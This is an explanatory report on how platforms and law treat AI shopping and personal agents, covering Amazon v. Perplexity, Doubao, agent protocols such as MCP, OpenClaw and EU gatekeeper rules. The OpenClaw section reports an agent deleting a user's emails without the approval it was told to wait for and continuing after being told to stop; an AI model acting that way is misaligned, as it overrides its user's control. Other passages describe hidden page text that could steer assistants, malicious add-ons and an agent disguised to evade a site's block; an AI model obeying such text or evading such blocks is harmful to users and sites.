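An assistant with all the access it needs on a phone or laptop can still fail because a shop or airline doesn't want it on its website. The main court case on this so far is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US lawsuit over the AI assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser. Perplexity has won the argument about hacking law for now, but Amazon can and does still block assistants.

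### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet runs on the user's own computer, like Chrome, and has an optional AI agent that the court calls the Assistant. If a user logs in to Amazon and asks the Assistant for a lunchbox under $20, Comet requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which determine the next step and send back instructions. The Assistant clicks, Amazon sends another page to the user's computer, and this repeats until the lunchbox is in the cart. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's servers directly.

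The last point decided the appeal. The court took its description of the system from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and others in support of Perplexity.

Amazon asked Perplexity to keep its agents out of the store about a year before suing, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Perplexity agreed, but started sending them there again when it released Comet. Amazon then blocked Comet, and Perplexity got around the block with a software update, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. The two companies disagree about whether Perplexity did this knowingly.

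Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge called the case close but granted a preliminary injunction, an order to keep the Assistant off Amazon while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order and then vacated it on August 4.

### Who entered Amazon's computers?

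The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. A company can sue over a violation that costs it at least $5,000 in a year, and Amazon's staff had spent many hours building tools to detect and block Comet. The district judge reasoned that Perplexity had the customers' permission to enter their accounts but not Amazon's. The appeals court did not decide the question of permission because it doubted that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers.

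At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung said much of the case depended on "the proper analogy". One possible analogy, Stockopedia reports, was that the user hands Perplexity a key and Perplexity uses it to go in. Perplexity preferred to compare its Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details without anyone thinking that Apple has entered Amazon. Amazon replied that Safari only displays pages, whereas the Assistant acts by itself under the direction of Perplexity's servers.

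Amazon relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that gathered a person's contacts from several social networks. For a promotion, it caused messages to go out to its users' Facebook friends, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable even though its users had agreed to share the promotion. This helps Amazon because it means a user's consent doesn't override a website's refusal. But the judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers.

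Perplexity relied on *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a 2022 district court ruling. BrandTotal's browser extension recorded data that Facebook had already sent to people during normal use of the site. The court did not treat this as access to Meta's computers, because the extension wasn't communicating with them. Clicks by Comet's Assistant, however, cause the browser to request new pages from Amazon.

Smith (2026), writing for the three judges in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, acknowledged that neither precedent fits well. The law's "whoever" means a person or a company, so the Assistant can't break this law by itself. Perplexity is a company, so the judges still had to decide whether it had used the Assistant as a tool to get in. On the evidence before them, they decided that it hadn't, because the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help and Perplexity did not gain entry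 just by receiving screenshots and sending instructions.

Perplexity's position is roughly that it only helps users get into accounts that are already theirs. Amazon would object that it owns the site and that users are there only with its permission.

Smith's other argument applies whatever route the data takes. The CFAA is primarily a criminal law, so courts must resolve real ambiguity in favour of the accused. If Perplexity's access were illegal, a customer who asked it to buy a lunchbox could be guilty of helping it commit a crime. Smith doubted that Congress wanted this.

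The reasoning on California's law is less developed. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, on Eric Goldman's blog, notes that this law is broader than the CFAA. It also covers anyone who causes a computer to be accessed, which describes Perplexity's instructions better than "accesses" does. The judges still reached the same conclusion, that the user, not Perplexity, was responsible for the access.

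Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What Amazon can still do

The August ruling is a prediction, based on the evidence so far, about who would win. It binds federal courts only in the western states that the Ninth Circuit covers, although these include both companies' home states. Smith also limited the ruling to the technology the parties described.

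An assistant that runs on its provider's own servers might therefore lose such a case. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a browser on OpenAI's computers, where the user could log in to her accounts. She would get the same lunchbox as with Comet, but OpenAI's servers would communicate directly with the shop's. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) points out that a provider could still be liable if it communicates more directly with a website or if its assistant acts more autonomously.

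It seems odd for the legality of a task to depend on where the browser runs, which most users neither know nor care about. The one practical reason to treat the two designs differently is that a provider that keeps thousands of customers logged in on its own servers is more attractive to thieves than software on one person's laptop. That is a reason for stricter security, but it has little to do with who accessed the shop.

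The ruling also doesn't prevent Amazon from regulating access through its terms of service. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. The August ruling depends on whether those servers contact Amazon's, so the case could change greatly if the disputed statement is about that.

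Contract law has a drawback for Amazon because the people who agreed to its terms are mainly its customers. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who shop through Comet, but it would lose their orders. To use the terms against Perplexity, it would probably have to show that Perplexity had also accepted them or had wrongly led customers to break them.

Amazon can block an assistant it recognizes without going to court. On September 20 it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to shop there saw a pop-up about "an unauthorized AI agent". Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). Since February 2026, eBay has prohibited agents that place orders without human review, according to Swipe Insight's *Amazon and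 eBay block third-party AI tools*. The Ninth Circuit's decision made it harder to punish Perplexity as a hacker, but it didn't give customers a right to shop through an assistant.

### Whether an assistant must identify itself

Each time a browser requests a page, it sends a short line of text, the *user-agent string*, that normally names the browser. Amazon wanted Comet's string to show when the Assistant was active, which would have let Amazon block it. Amazon alleges that Comet presented itself as Google Chrome instead, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It’s a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Smith called this the core of the dispute but did not decide whether an assistant has to identify itself.

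According to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*, Perplexity argues that an agent has the same permissions as its user. On this view, Amazon doesn't need to know that an agent is placing an order, just as it doesn't need to know that a secretary is ordering printer paper on her employer's account. Amazon compares agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which operate openly and respect a restaurant's or airline's decision not to take part.

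For a single purchase, Comet is more like a secretary, because it uses the customer's own account and doesn't resell anything. But Perplexity supplies the same software to many customers, so one security flaw could affect all of them at once. A shop would find such a flaw much harder to trace if it couldn't tell which orders came through Comet.

An assistant that identifies itself is easy to shut out. In November 2025, Amazon added rules against "ChatGPT-User", the program that fetches live information when someone asks ChatGPT a question, and against OpenAI's search crawler. These programs help answer about 50 million shopping queries a day, according to a paper by OpenAI's economists cited in Modern Retail (2025). Amazon could name the programs in its rules because they identify themselves, but an assistant disguised as Chrome might have got in.

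A duty to identify assistants would therefore let websites block any of them, unless the law also limited the websites' reasons for refusing. But without identification, a website can't set a separate speed limit for assistants or ask for extra confirmation before an expensive order. The string alone isn't enough, because anyone can copy it, and a criminal could pass off a program as Comet. A website would need something harder to forge, such as a cryptographic signature.

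### What platforms stand to lose

Amazon sells advertising to merchants, and far fewer people see the advertisements if assistants look for products on shoppers' behalf. Perplexity says this is Amazon's real worry, while Amazon says it is concerned about a "degraded shopping experience", according to FindLaw. Amazon's advertising revenue was about $56 billion in 2024. If assistants did a tenth of the shopping and advertisers cut their spending in proportion, Amazon would lose more than $5 billion a year. Advertisers would have good reason to spend less, since the AI models in the imitation shop were slightly less likely to choose products labelled "Sponsored".

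Lin and colleagues add that platforms lose control over ranking, so merchants might pay the assistant's provider instead of Amazon for prominence. Amazon would also lose data on how its customers shop, as any shop does when an agent makes the purchase.

A platform can offer its own assistant, but Lin and colleagues doubt that this is enough. Amazon's assistant can shop and Uber's can order a ride, while a general assistant can book a flight, a hotel and a taxi that fits the arrival time. Platform assistants are less confined to their own services than they suggest, because Amazon's Buy for Me agent also buys from other companies' shops. Amazon says the agent covered 65,000 products at launch and now covers more than half a million. Those shops should be able to refuse Amazon's agent on the same terms that Amazon demands for refusing other companies' agents.

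Charging for an API or closing it doesn't stop assistants that operate a website through the screen. Lin and colleagues think that platforms will struggle to tell these assistants from people, though Amazon did detect Comet, at least for a while, and Muse. They warn that platforms may secretly sabotage assistants. A shop could put text in its user agreement, or a pattern in a background image, that people ignore but that makes an assistant click in a loop or choose a promoted product.

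This trick would be hard to do well because it would have to work on models the shop knows nothing about, survive each redesign of the page and not disturb human customers. Lin and colleagues don't report that any platform has tried it, and they call such disruption possible rather than inevitable, since platforms and assistants could share revenue instead. But it would be worse for users than an open block such as Amazon's pop-up, which shows them who stopped the purchase. If their assistant kept failing, they would probably blame the assistant.

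### Doubao and the Chinese apps

Chinese app companies stopped an assistant within days, without going to court. In December 2025, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released a test version of its Doubao phone assistant on a ZTE phone. The assistant could read the screen and tap through other companies' apps. ZTE had built the necessary permissions into the phone, so the operating system did not block the assistant.

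Users soon reported that the messaging app WeChat was logging them out. Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, and the payment app Alipay also blocked the assistant. Tencent, which owns WeChat, indicated that its existing security checks were probably responsible and that it had taken no special action. ByteDance removed the assistant's ability to operate WeChat, then restricted its use in financial apps and some games.

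A messaging app has a better reason than a shop to be careful about letting in a user's assistant, as Zhang and Xu (2026) show in *Delegation Rights* using the dispute between WeChat and Doubao. An assistant that summarizes a group chat reads messages from people who never agreed to that, and a friend who gets a warm reply may not know whether a person wrote it. These concerns don't explain the refusals at Taobao, where most of the information belongs to the shopper. Tencent and Alibaba also had a commercial reason to keep Doubao out, because it competes with their own AI assistants.

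### Fraud, server load and other people's data

Websites look for automated behaviour partly because criminals use bots to try out stolen passwords. Suppose a shop detects 1,000 automated logins a day and all of them are criminal. It can safely block them all. If customers then start using assistants that look much the same to the shop, and these add 99,000 logins a day, only 1% of automated logins are criminal. The shop must either block 99 honest logins for each criminal one or find a better way to tell them apart. It faces this problem even if every assistant works perfectly.

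Amazon had much less evidence that Comet itself was dangerous. Its expert listed several security risks, but only one involved a shopping website, which wasn't Amazon. Perplexity said the expert couldn't fully reproduce the risks, and that it had fixed any there were. Smith found that this gave Amazon's argument only limited support. Amazon's witnesses also said the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option. That may be true, but customers choose to use the Assistant and can stop.

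Assistants can also burden a website's servers. A person shopping for a tent might open eight pages, while a thorough assistant might open 200 and then buy elsewhere. If it did this for 10,000 people, the shop would serve two million pages instead of 80,000, possibly without a single sale. Limiting how many pages each account can request would solve most of this without a ban.

Data protection is harder. A screenshot of an Amazon account can show the user's past orders and the names and addresses of people she has sent presents to. She can agree to share her own data with Perplexity, but those people haven't agreed to share theirs. Amazon also says that Muse appears to capture and store customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse keeps them in secure storage and can use them without seeing them. Both statements could be true, but an independent inspection would be more useful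 than either company's word.

Lost advertising revenue differs from fraud because nobody has broken in or taken money. A shop has no obvious right to make customers look at advertisements, and it still earns money when an assistant buys something. A news website that depends on advertising has a stronger complaint, because an assistant can read the article for the user and the publisher then earns nothing. A rule that works for shops could therefore ruin newspapers. Trade groups for news publishers, retailers and airlines filed briefs in the Amazon appeal.

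### A right to choose who does the clicking

Zhang and Xu ask whether a person who may do something in her own account should also be free to have software do it for her, a freedom they call a *delegation right*. The assistant acts in her name and may do only what she has authorized and could do herself. She must be able to withdraw her authorization at any time. The assistant gets no new API, and it may not defeat security checks or ignore limits on how often it can request pages. A delegation right is narrower than a general right to automate, and it differs from data portability because the data can stay where it is.

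Their economic model has a user, an assistant's provider and a platform. Each invests before they bargain over how to split the gains, and they can't set these investments by contract. The user might write detailed instructions, and the provider might adapt its assistant to the platform. Under *platform control*, the platform can then threaten to block the assistant and demand a larger share, which economists call *hold-up*. Under *user control*, the platform can't block the assistant.

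Suppose the user, the platform and the assistant's provider can produce €60 of value together. The user and the platform could produce €30 without the assistant, and the provider and the platform could produce €12 without the user's effort, perhaps through an official partnership. Under platform control, the user and the provider can produce nothing without the platform's consent, but under user control they can produce €18.

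The model divides the €60 using the *Shapley value*, which gives each of the three the average amount it adds across every possible order of joining. If the platform joins last, it adds all €60 under platform control but only €42 under user control, because the other two already have €18.

| Who decides about the assistant | User's share | Provider's share | Platform's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | €21 | €12 | €27 |
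| User | €24 | €15 | €21 |

The shares affect what people build. Say the provider could spend €2.20 to make its assistant more reliable on this platform. This would add €6 to the total and €3 to what the user and provider could produce without the platform's consent. If nothing else changes, the provider gets a third of the €6, plus a sixth of the €3 under user control. It would earn €2 under platform control and €2.50 under user control, so it would recover the €2.20 and make the improvement only under user control.

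The main result, which generalizes this example, is that users and providers invest at least as much under user control as under platform control, and usually more. It assumes that the three parties' investments reinforce one another, so that a better assistant makes a better website more valuable, and that investments settle at a stable level that doesn't jump when conditions change slightly. These assumptions are reasonable for shopping, but less so where an assistant replaces something the platform has built, such as its own recommendations.

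In this model, user control doesn't weaken the platform's incentive to invest, but only because the €18 that the user and provider can produce without the platform's consent is assumed not to depend on how good the platform is. That assumption is questionable, because an assistant that shops on Amazon against Amazon's wishes still benefits from its warehouses, reviews and fraud checks. If an improvement by the platform adds €6 to the total without changing the €18, the platform gets €2 of that under either rule. If the improvement also adds €3 to the €18, the platform gets only €1 under user control, so Amazon would have less reason to improve its shop.

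Zhang and Xu's main worry about user control is safety, because the provider doesn't bear all the harm its assistant causes. In the model it bears a third, so it wouldn't spend €1 to prevent €2.40 of harm. But that is also true under platform control. The model also uses a single number for the assistant's skill and safety, a simplification that Zhang and Xu acknowledge. Providers invest more under user control, so in the model their assistants also become safer. A real company could easily make its assistant faster without making it safer. Zhang and Xu conclude that platform control is better where infrastructure or other people's privacy matters most. That is sensible, but they assume a point at which platform control becomes the better choice and don't derive it from the model.

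They propose *certified delegation* as a compromise. An assistant that meets standards for authorization, security, record-keeping and limited data use would have a right to use the platform, which couldn't refuse it merely for being automated. The platform could still block any assistant that didn't meet the standards. As with Android, the question is who sets the standards and who checks them, and Amazon would be a poor choice for either job. The compromise would probably have required Perplexity to stop disguising the Comet Assistant, if it did so, and Amazon to allow it once it had passed.

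## Do open protocols and user-run assistants keep the interface open?

Amazon and Perplexity went to court over an assistant that used the on-screen interface. Many companies prefer to deal with assistants through a *protocol*, a published set of rules for how programs exchange messages. Anyone may use an open protocol, just as anyone may set up an email server. But an email server can refuse messages, and in the same way a company that adopts an open protocol can still choose which assistants it deals with.

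### How the Model Context Protocol works

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Suppose someone asks an assistant for a table for four on Friday, and a restaurant-booking company runs an MCP server, a program that answers assistants' requests. The official specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes an exchange that would go like this:

1. The assistant's app asks the server which tools it offers. The server sends a list, which might include "find_table" and "book_table". Each entry has a description in ordinary language and a precise account of the inputs it needs, such as a date and a number of guests.
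2. The app passes the list to the model along with the user's request. The model picks "find_table" and fills in Friday's date and four guests.
3. The app sends this call to the server in a fixed format. The server checks it and looks for free tables.
4. The server returns the result, perhaps a table at 18:30 and another at 21:00. The model reads it and either asks the user or calls "book_table".

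If the restaurant wants a phone number, the server can reply that it needs more input. The app then asks the user and repeats the call with the answer.

A common protocol such as MCP reduces duplicated work. Connecting ten assistants to 1,000 services separately would take 10,000 connectors, but with MCP each company builds its own side once, for a total of 1,010 implementations. This helps newcomers most, because a new assistant can connect to existing servers without its developer having to persuade each company to write software for it.

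ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support MCP. Monthly downloads of its software kits reached nearly half a billion by July 2026, up from 97 million the previous December, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). Automated systems download the same kit repeatedly, so these figures are a poor measure of how many people use MCP.

The specification lets the model choose which tool to call. It recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but doesn't require this, so an assistant that books the 21:00 table without asking still complies with the protocol.

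### Agents, shops and payments

MCP connects an assistant to tools, while Agent2Agent (A2A) connects it to other agents. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) explains that each agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do and how to reach it, and that other agents can read the card and hand over a task. A traveller's assistant could ask an airline's agent to trace a lost suitcase and collect the answer two days later. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers shopping, from finding a product to following the order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) provides evidence that the user authorized a payment. The newest, the Personal Agent Protocol, covers how an assistant signs in to a business for a customer. Meta and Sierra, which makes customer-service agents, announced it in October 2026 with partners including Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according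 to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026).

| Protocol | Who governs it |
|---|---|
| MCP | Its own maintainers, within the Agentic AI Foundation |
| A2A | A project of the same foundation since August 2026, originally Google's |
| UCP | A council of ten companies, including Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft |
| AP2 | Google has contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, whose payments group has chairs from Mastercard and Visa |
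| Personal Agent Protocol | Sierra and Meta are developing it with their partners |

Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The Agentic AI Foundation had more than 250 members by August 2026, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). Its board decides on money, members and new projects, but according to Model Context Protocol (2025), each project keeps control of its own technical direction.

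Two lead maintainers have the final say over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). They can veto any decision and appoint or remove the core maintainers below them. The governance rules give maintainer positions to individuals and reserve no seats for companies, and the core maintainers include staff from Amazon and OpenAI. But both lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic.

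Anthropic would still find it hard to turn this into a chokepoint. MCP's licence lets anyone copy the protocol and develop a separate version, and the project gives at least twelve months' notice before it removes a feature. A separate version would be useful only if the big assistants and services adopted it, but several of the companies that run them have enough money and engineers to credibly threaten to develop one. Anthropic's employees have more influence over which problems the protocol solves first.

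The foundation has already helped two competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, agree on how services can show forms and other interactive displays inside their assistants. OpenAI had its own method for ChatGPT and worked with Anthropic to turn it into a shared extension called MCP Apps, according to *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). Nalley chairs the foundation's board and works for Amazon. A restaurant can now build one seating plan and show it in both ChatGPT and Claude. Guests see more of what the restaurant offers than they would in a two-sentence summary.

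Joining a protocol's governing body doesn't oblige a company to open its own shop to other companies' assistants. Amazon and Meta joined UCP's council on the same day in April 2026, according to Universal Commerce Protocol (2026), and five months later Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse. UCP also seemed to have few users at that point. *Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) put the number of sites that had adopted it at 26, although the count may miss shops that use it through a larger company.

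### The app directory

ChatGPT shows how an assistant's owner can keep control while using an open protocol. Its apps run on MCP, so any developer can build one, but OpenAI reviews an app before listing it in ChatGPT's directory. OpenAI opened the directory to outside submissions in December 2025. Its published rules at that time allowed apps to sell physical goods but not digital ones, such as e-books, subscriptions and game credits.

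The rules also banned advertisements in apps, limited the data apps could collect, and barred developers from writing descriptions that told the model to prefer their app to others. These protections are sensible, given how easily sellers' tricks influenced some models in the simulated market. But OpenAI wrote the rules and judged who had followed them. It could also give apps it considered especially useful a better place in the directory or suggest them to users unprompted, and developers who disagreed with its decisions had little recourse.

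ChatGPT also has a developer mode that lets some users connect a server that isn't in the directory. This is useful to programmers, but it won't bring many customers to a business such as a restaurant.

### Which tool the model picks

If three booking companies each offer a tool called "find_table", MCP doesn't determine which one the model should use. The assistant's owner can load all three or only one, and decide the order in which the model reads them. That order could matter a great deal, because some of the models in the shopping experiments strongly favoured products in certain positions.

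The owner also decides which servers to trust. A server can label a tool as harmless, for example because it only reads information, but under the specification, apps should ignore such labels unless they come from a trusted server. This is good security advice, but it means an app could run a partner's tool immediately and interrupt the user with a warning each time the model chose a competitor's. Most users would probably drift towards the partner's tool, even though both companies used the same protocol.

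### Which assistants a service admits

Services have a similar power over assistants. MCP lets a server show different tools to different callers, depending on each caller's permissions. An airline could let a partner's assistant change seats and claim refunds, while others could only search for flights. The specification also requires servers to limit how often an assistant can call a tool, but lets them choose the limit, so the airline might allow its partner 1,000 calls a minute and a newcomer five. A service can also charge for access even if the protocol is open. Lin and colleagues note that X and Reddit already charge steep fees for their APIs.

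Since July 2026, every MCP request has also included the name of the app that sent it. An app could send a false name, but services can ask for stronger proof of identity before giving it access to a customer's account. Services can therefore block an assistant that uses MCP more easily than they can block one like Comet.

WeChat logged out users of the Doubao assistant, but it allows some other assistants. The Agentic AI Foundation reports that WeChat is among the first big apps to connect through A2A to the assistants of Huawei and other phone makers, so people can ask the assistants to send messages or start calls. This helps people with those phones, but not users of an assistant that WeChat has decided not to allow.

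### Sign-in and payment

The Personal Agent Protocol is more open at the start of a visit. An assistant looks for connection instructions in a file at a standard address on a company's website. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), published by the independent tracker poppy.md, reports that the assistant can check stock or ask about returns without signing in. If the task involves a customer's account, the customer signs in and chooses whether the assistant may only read information or also make changes.

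The first draft, published in October 2026, offered only those two choices. Someone who lets an assistant reorder €12 shampoo can't use the protocol to stop it from buying a €900 television. She would have to rely on a limit set by the shop, her card issuer or the assistant's owner, which gives each of them another rule to set.

Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, argues that companies will make their money from things around the standard. Neely singles out who helps agents find businesses, who sets the default permissions, who sees the session and who pays when an agent makes a mistake. This is one consultant's opinion about a very new protocol, but it fits the history of email. Nobody owns the email standards, yet a small company has a serious problem if Gmail sends its messages to the spam folder.

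Some of the largest gatekeepers are already involved in agent payments. Visa and OpenAI agreed in June 2026 to make it easier for shops to accept Visa payments that agents start, according to PYMNTS's *Visa and OpenAI Unlock Agentic Commerce* (2026). The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets sign-in standards, has a second group working on how users delegate actions to agents, with chairs from Google, OpenAI and the pharmacy company CVS Health. Banks and shops need to know that an agent has its user's permission to spend money. But if they accepted only agents approved by a few large companies, a small assistant could support every protocol and still be unable to buy things for its user.

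Having several protocols gives businesses some choice. Stripe and Shopify support the Personal Agent Protocol and also take part in a rival one run by Visa, according to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026). Large companies can afford to support both. A shop with one part-time programmer may have to choose one, or pay a company like Shopify to handle it.

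### Assistants that work for the user

A protocol also can't determine whose interests an assistant serves. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar distinguish representatives from go-betweens. A lawyer represents one client, while a matchmaker deals with both sides and may care mostly about the fee. They see today's platforms as go-betweens that pursue their own profit and set the terms on which everyone else can deal.

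A *platform agent* is an assistant that continues this arrangement. An *agent advocate* represents only its user. It could run on her own computer or in an encrypted private cloud, where she could see what it did and what data it collected. Most real assistants would fall between the two. An assistant funded by subscriptions that takes no money from shops is closer to an advocate than one that sells advertisements, even if both run on company servers.

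Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar expect platform agents to win by default. The large platforms already have users, and records of how those users work can help them build better agents. They have spent billions on AI and want a return. They can buy a promising competitor or undercut it. Replacing them with challengers may not help much, because some challengers want to become platforms themselves. OpenAI's decision in 2026 to put advertisements in ChatGPT fits that prediction, while Anthropic's promise to keep them out of Claude does not, at least so far.

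They propose three remedies. Governments should widen access to computing power and to capable models that no platform owns. Regulators should stop platforms from shutting advocates out. Agents also need shared infrastructure, including protocols, credentials that show who is responsible for an agent, and *clearinghouses*. These independent services would check transactions for fraud or collusion and help people whose agents had been cheated.

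A clearinghouse that every agent had to use could charge for its service, as card networks charge shops, unless it had competitors or a cap on its fees. Supporters argue that clearinghouses wouldn't turn into new platforms because each would do one job, but card networks also do one main job.

They also concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company that starts by building advocates could later be tempted to build platform agents. They answer that a user-centred company can build an advocate without waiting for the platforms to cooperate. That looks less reassuring now that Amazon and eBay have restricted outside agents.

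### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is the best-known attempt to give people an assistant they run themselves. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It is free and open-source, runs on the user's computer, and takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It can edit files, run commands, operate a browser and start tasks on a schedule. It keeps its memory in text files, so users can read everything it has stored about them and copy it elsewhere.

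By March 2026, more than 200,000 people had starred OpenClaw on the software site GitHub, a very large number for such a young project. A star takes one click and doesn't mean that the person installed the software. Even if everyone who starred it had installed it, they would have equalled only about 0.02% of the people who use ChatGPT's mobile app each month.

OpenClaw's openness also attracted criminals. Users can extend it with add-ons called skills, which anyone could upload to a public marketplace. In February 2026, the security company Koi Security checked all 2,857 skills there and found that 341, about 12%, were malicious. Many tried to install software that steals passwords. Popular skills were probably safer, but new users had no easy way to tell which skills were malicious. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, to check the skills.

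Researchers also found a flaw that let an attacker take control of OpenClaw if its user clicked a malicious link. The developers fixed it, but each user had to install the update, whereas a commercial provider can repair its own servers for everyone at once.

Running an assistant at home doesn't guarantee that it will follow instructions, either. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, told OpenClaw to suggest emails for deletion and wait for her approval. It began deleting them anyway and continued after she messaged it to stop, so she ran to her computer and shut it down. By her account, the software had lost her instruction to wait while condensing a long conversation. She was able to shut the program down, but she had struggled to supervise it despite her expertise in AI safety, and most people would do no better.

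These failures strengthen the case for some kind of approval process, and OpenAI's directory looks more attractive beside a marketplace where 12% of the add-ons were malicious. But several independent reviewers could check skills instead of the assistant's owner, and users could choose whose approval to rely on, as they already choose antivirus software.

### The model underneath

OpenClaw doesn't include a model, and many of its users connected it to Claude or to one of OpenAI's models. In April 2026 Anthropic stopped letting people run it on their ordinary Claude subscriptions, so they had to pay separately or change models. Anthropic had a legitimate reason for the change, because agents that run all day use far more computing power than a person chatting. But the change also showed that a model company can affect how people use an assistant it doesn't own. OpenClaw's users could switch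 to another model and keep their notes and connections, which is an advantage over an assistant tied to one company.

*Open-weight* models offer more protection, because anyone can download the trained model and run it. The developer can't withdraw a copy already on someone's disk or secretly change how it behaves. In late 2026, the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are still some months behind the leading closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the gap was about three months on average. It also found that a single high-end gaming graphics card could run models about as good as the best models from six to twelve months earlier.

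A delay of that length matters little for ordering dinner but more for security, because the two small open models in the simulated market were among the easiest for dishonest sellers to fool. An assistant run at home would have access to its owner's bank card and deal with the same sellers as an assistant using the latest model.

The best open-weight models are also too big for most home computers. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up about 500 gigabytes even when compressed to half a byte per parameter, while many laptops have 16 gigabytes of memory. Most people would therefore have to use a smaller model or pay a company to run a large one. Many firms can host the same model and compete on price, so paying one wouldn't bring back the old dependence. But users' requests would leave their computers, so they would have to trust the host with them.

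Another weakness, according to Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, is that open models come mostly from large companies, which could stop releasing them or use the licence to prohibit agents that threaten their business. Chinese developers must also follow their government's rules on content. Others can retrain a downloaded model to remove the resulting restrictions, as Perplexity did with a DeepSeek model in 2025, but they can't make a company release the next one.

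### Publicly funded assistants

This is why Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar want democratic governments to pay for public models. Some governments have started to. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a model whose weights and training data are open to everyone. The Dutch government put €13.5 million into a similar project, GPT-NL. Training the largest version of Apertus used specialized chips for a total of roughly six million hours. At a commercial rate of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $12 million, not counting salaries or earlier experiments.

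Models of this kind are affordable but well behind the best commercial ones, and keeping up would cost far more. In 2023 a US government task force estimated that a national computing resource for AI research would cost $2.6 billion over six years, which did not include running a household assistant for the whole country.

A model is also only one part of an assistant. Someone has to connect it to services, fix security flaws and help users when it makes mistakes, such as booking the wrong train. Computing costs grow with use. If they came to €2 a month per person, computing for three million users would cost €72 million a year, before any of that other work. A medium-sized country could afford this, but its parliament would ask why it should fund an assistant when people can use the free version of Gemini.

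A government that ran the main assistant could choose which facts people see and block its opponents from using it. It would be safer for the government to fund open models and computing power that universities, charities and small companies could use to build competing assistants. Those assistants would still need permission to access the phones and websites people use for their errands.

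## What duties could the law place on an assistant's provider?

Most people will probably keep using assistants run by companies, so lawmakers may decide to regulate those companies. They could treat a provider as a gatekeeper with duties to rivals and sellers, or require it to serve everyone who builds on its model on equal terms. They could also require it to act in its users' interest, or to disclose its payments and let outsiders test it. Each duty protects a different group, so a hotel, for example, would gain little from a provider's duty to act in the interest of the hotel's guests.

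### Gatekeeper status

The European Commission designates gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act (DMA) separately for each service. Google, for example, is a gatekeeper for its search engine, for Android and for Chrome. The law's fixed list of service types includes "virtual assistant" but not "AI assistant". It defines a virtual assistant as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and in response gives access to other services or controls devices. Lawmakers were thinking of Siri and Alexa, but an agent that books a table also fits this definition.

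An assistant that searches the web might count as a search engine instead, and one inside a browser, like Comet's, could come under the rules for browsers. The owner's duties depend heavily on the category.

| Duty | Virtual assistant | Search engine | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change defaults that lead to the owner's other services | Yes | No | Yes |
| Don't rank the owner's services above similar ones from rivals | Yes | Yes | No |
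| Let other companies' products connect as well as the owner's do | Yes | No | No |
| Share search data with competing search engines | No | Yes | No |
| Let users take their data elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The DMA's "virtual assistant" category looks like the best fit for AI assistants, because its duties cover both what connects to the assistant and what the assistant recommends. The ranking rule would apply even if the assistant booked one hotel without showing a list, since the DMA's definition of ranking includes cases where the user gets a single result.

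The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it is large enough (a market value of €75 billion suffices) and its service has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU for three years. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users in 2025 for ChatGPT's search function alone. Under the DMA, a virtual assistant's business users are the developers who make their apps accessible through it. A shop that an assistant visits through screen automation hasn't made anything accessible, so an assistant could place orders with 50,000 shops and still have hardly any business users under this definition. The Commission can update the counting method without a new law, and it can designate a company below the thresholds after an investigation.

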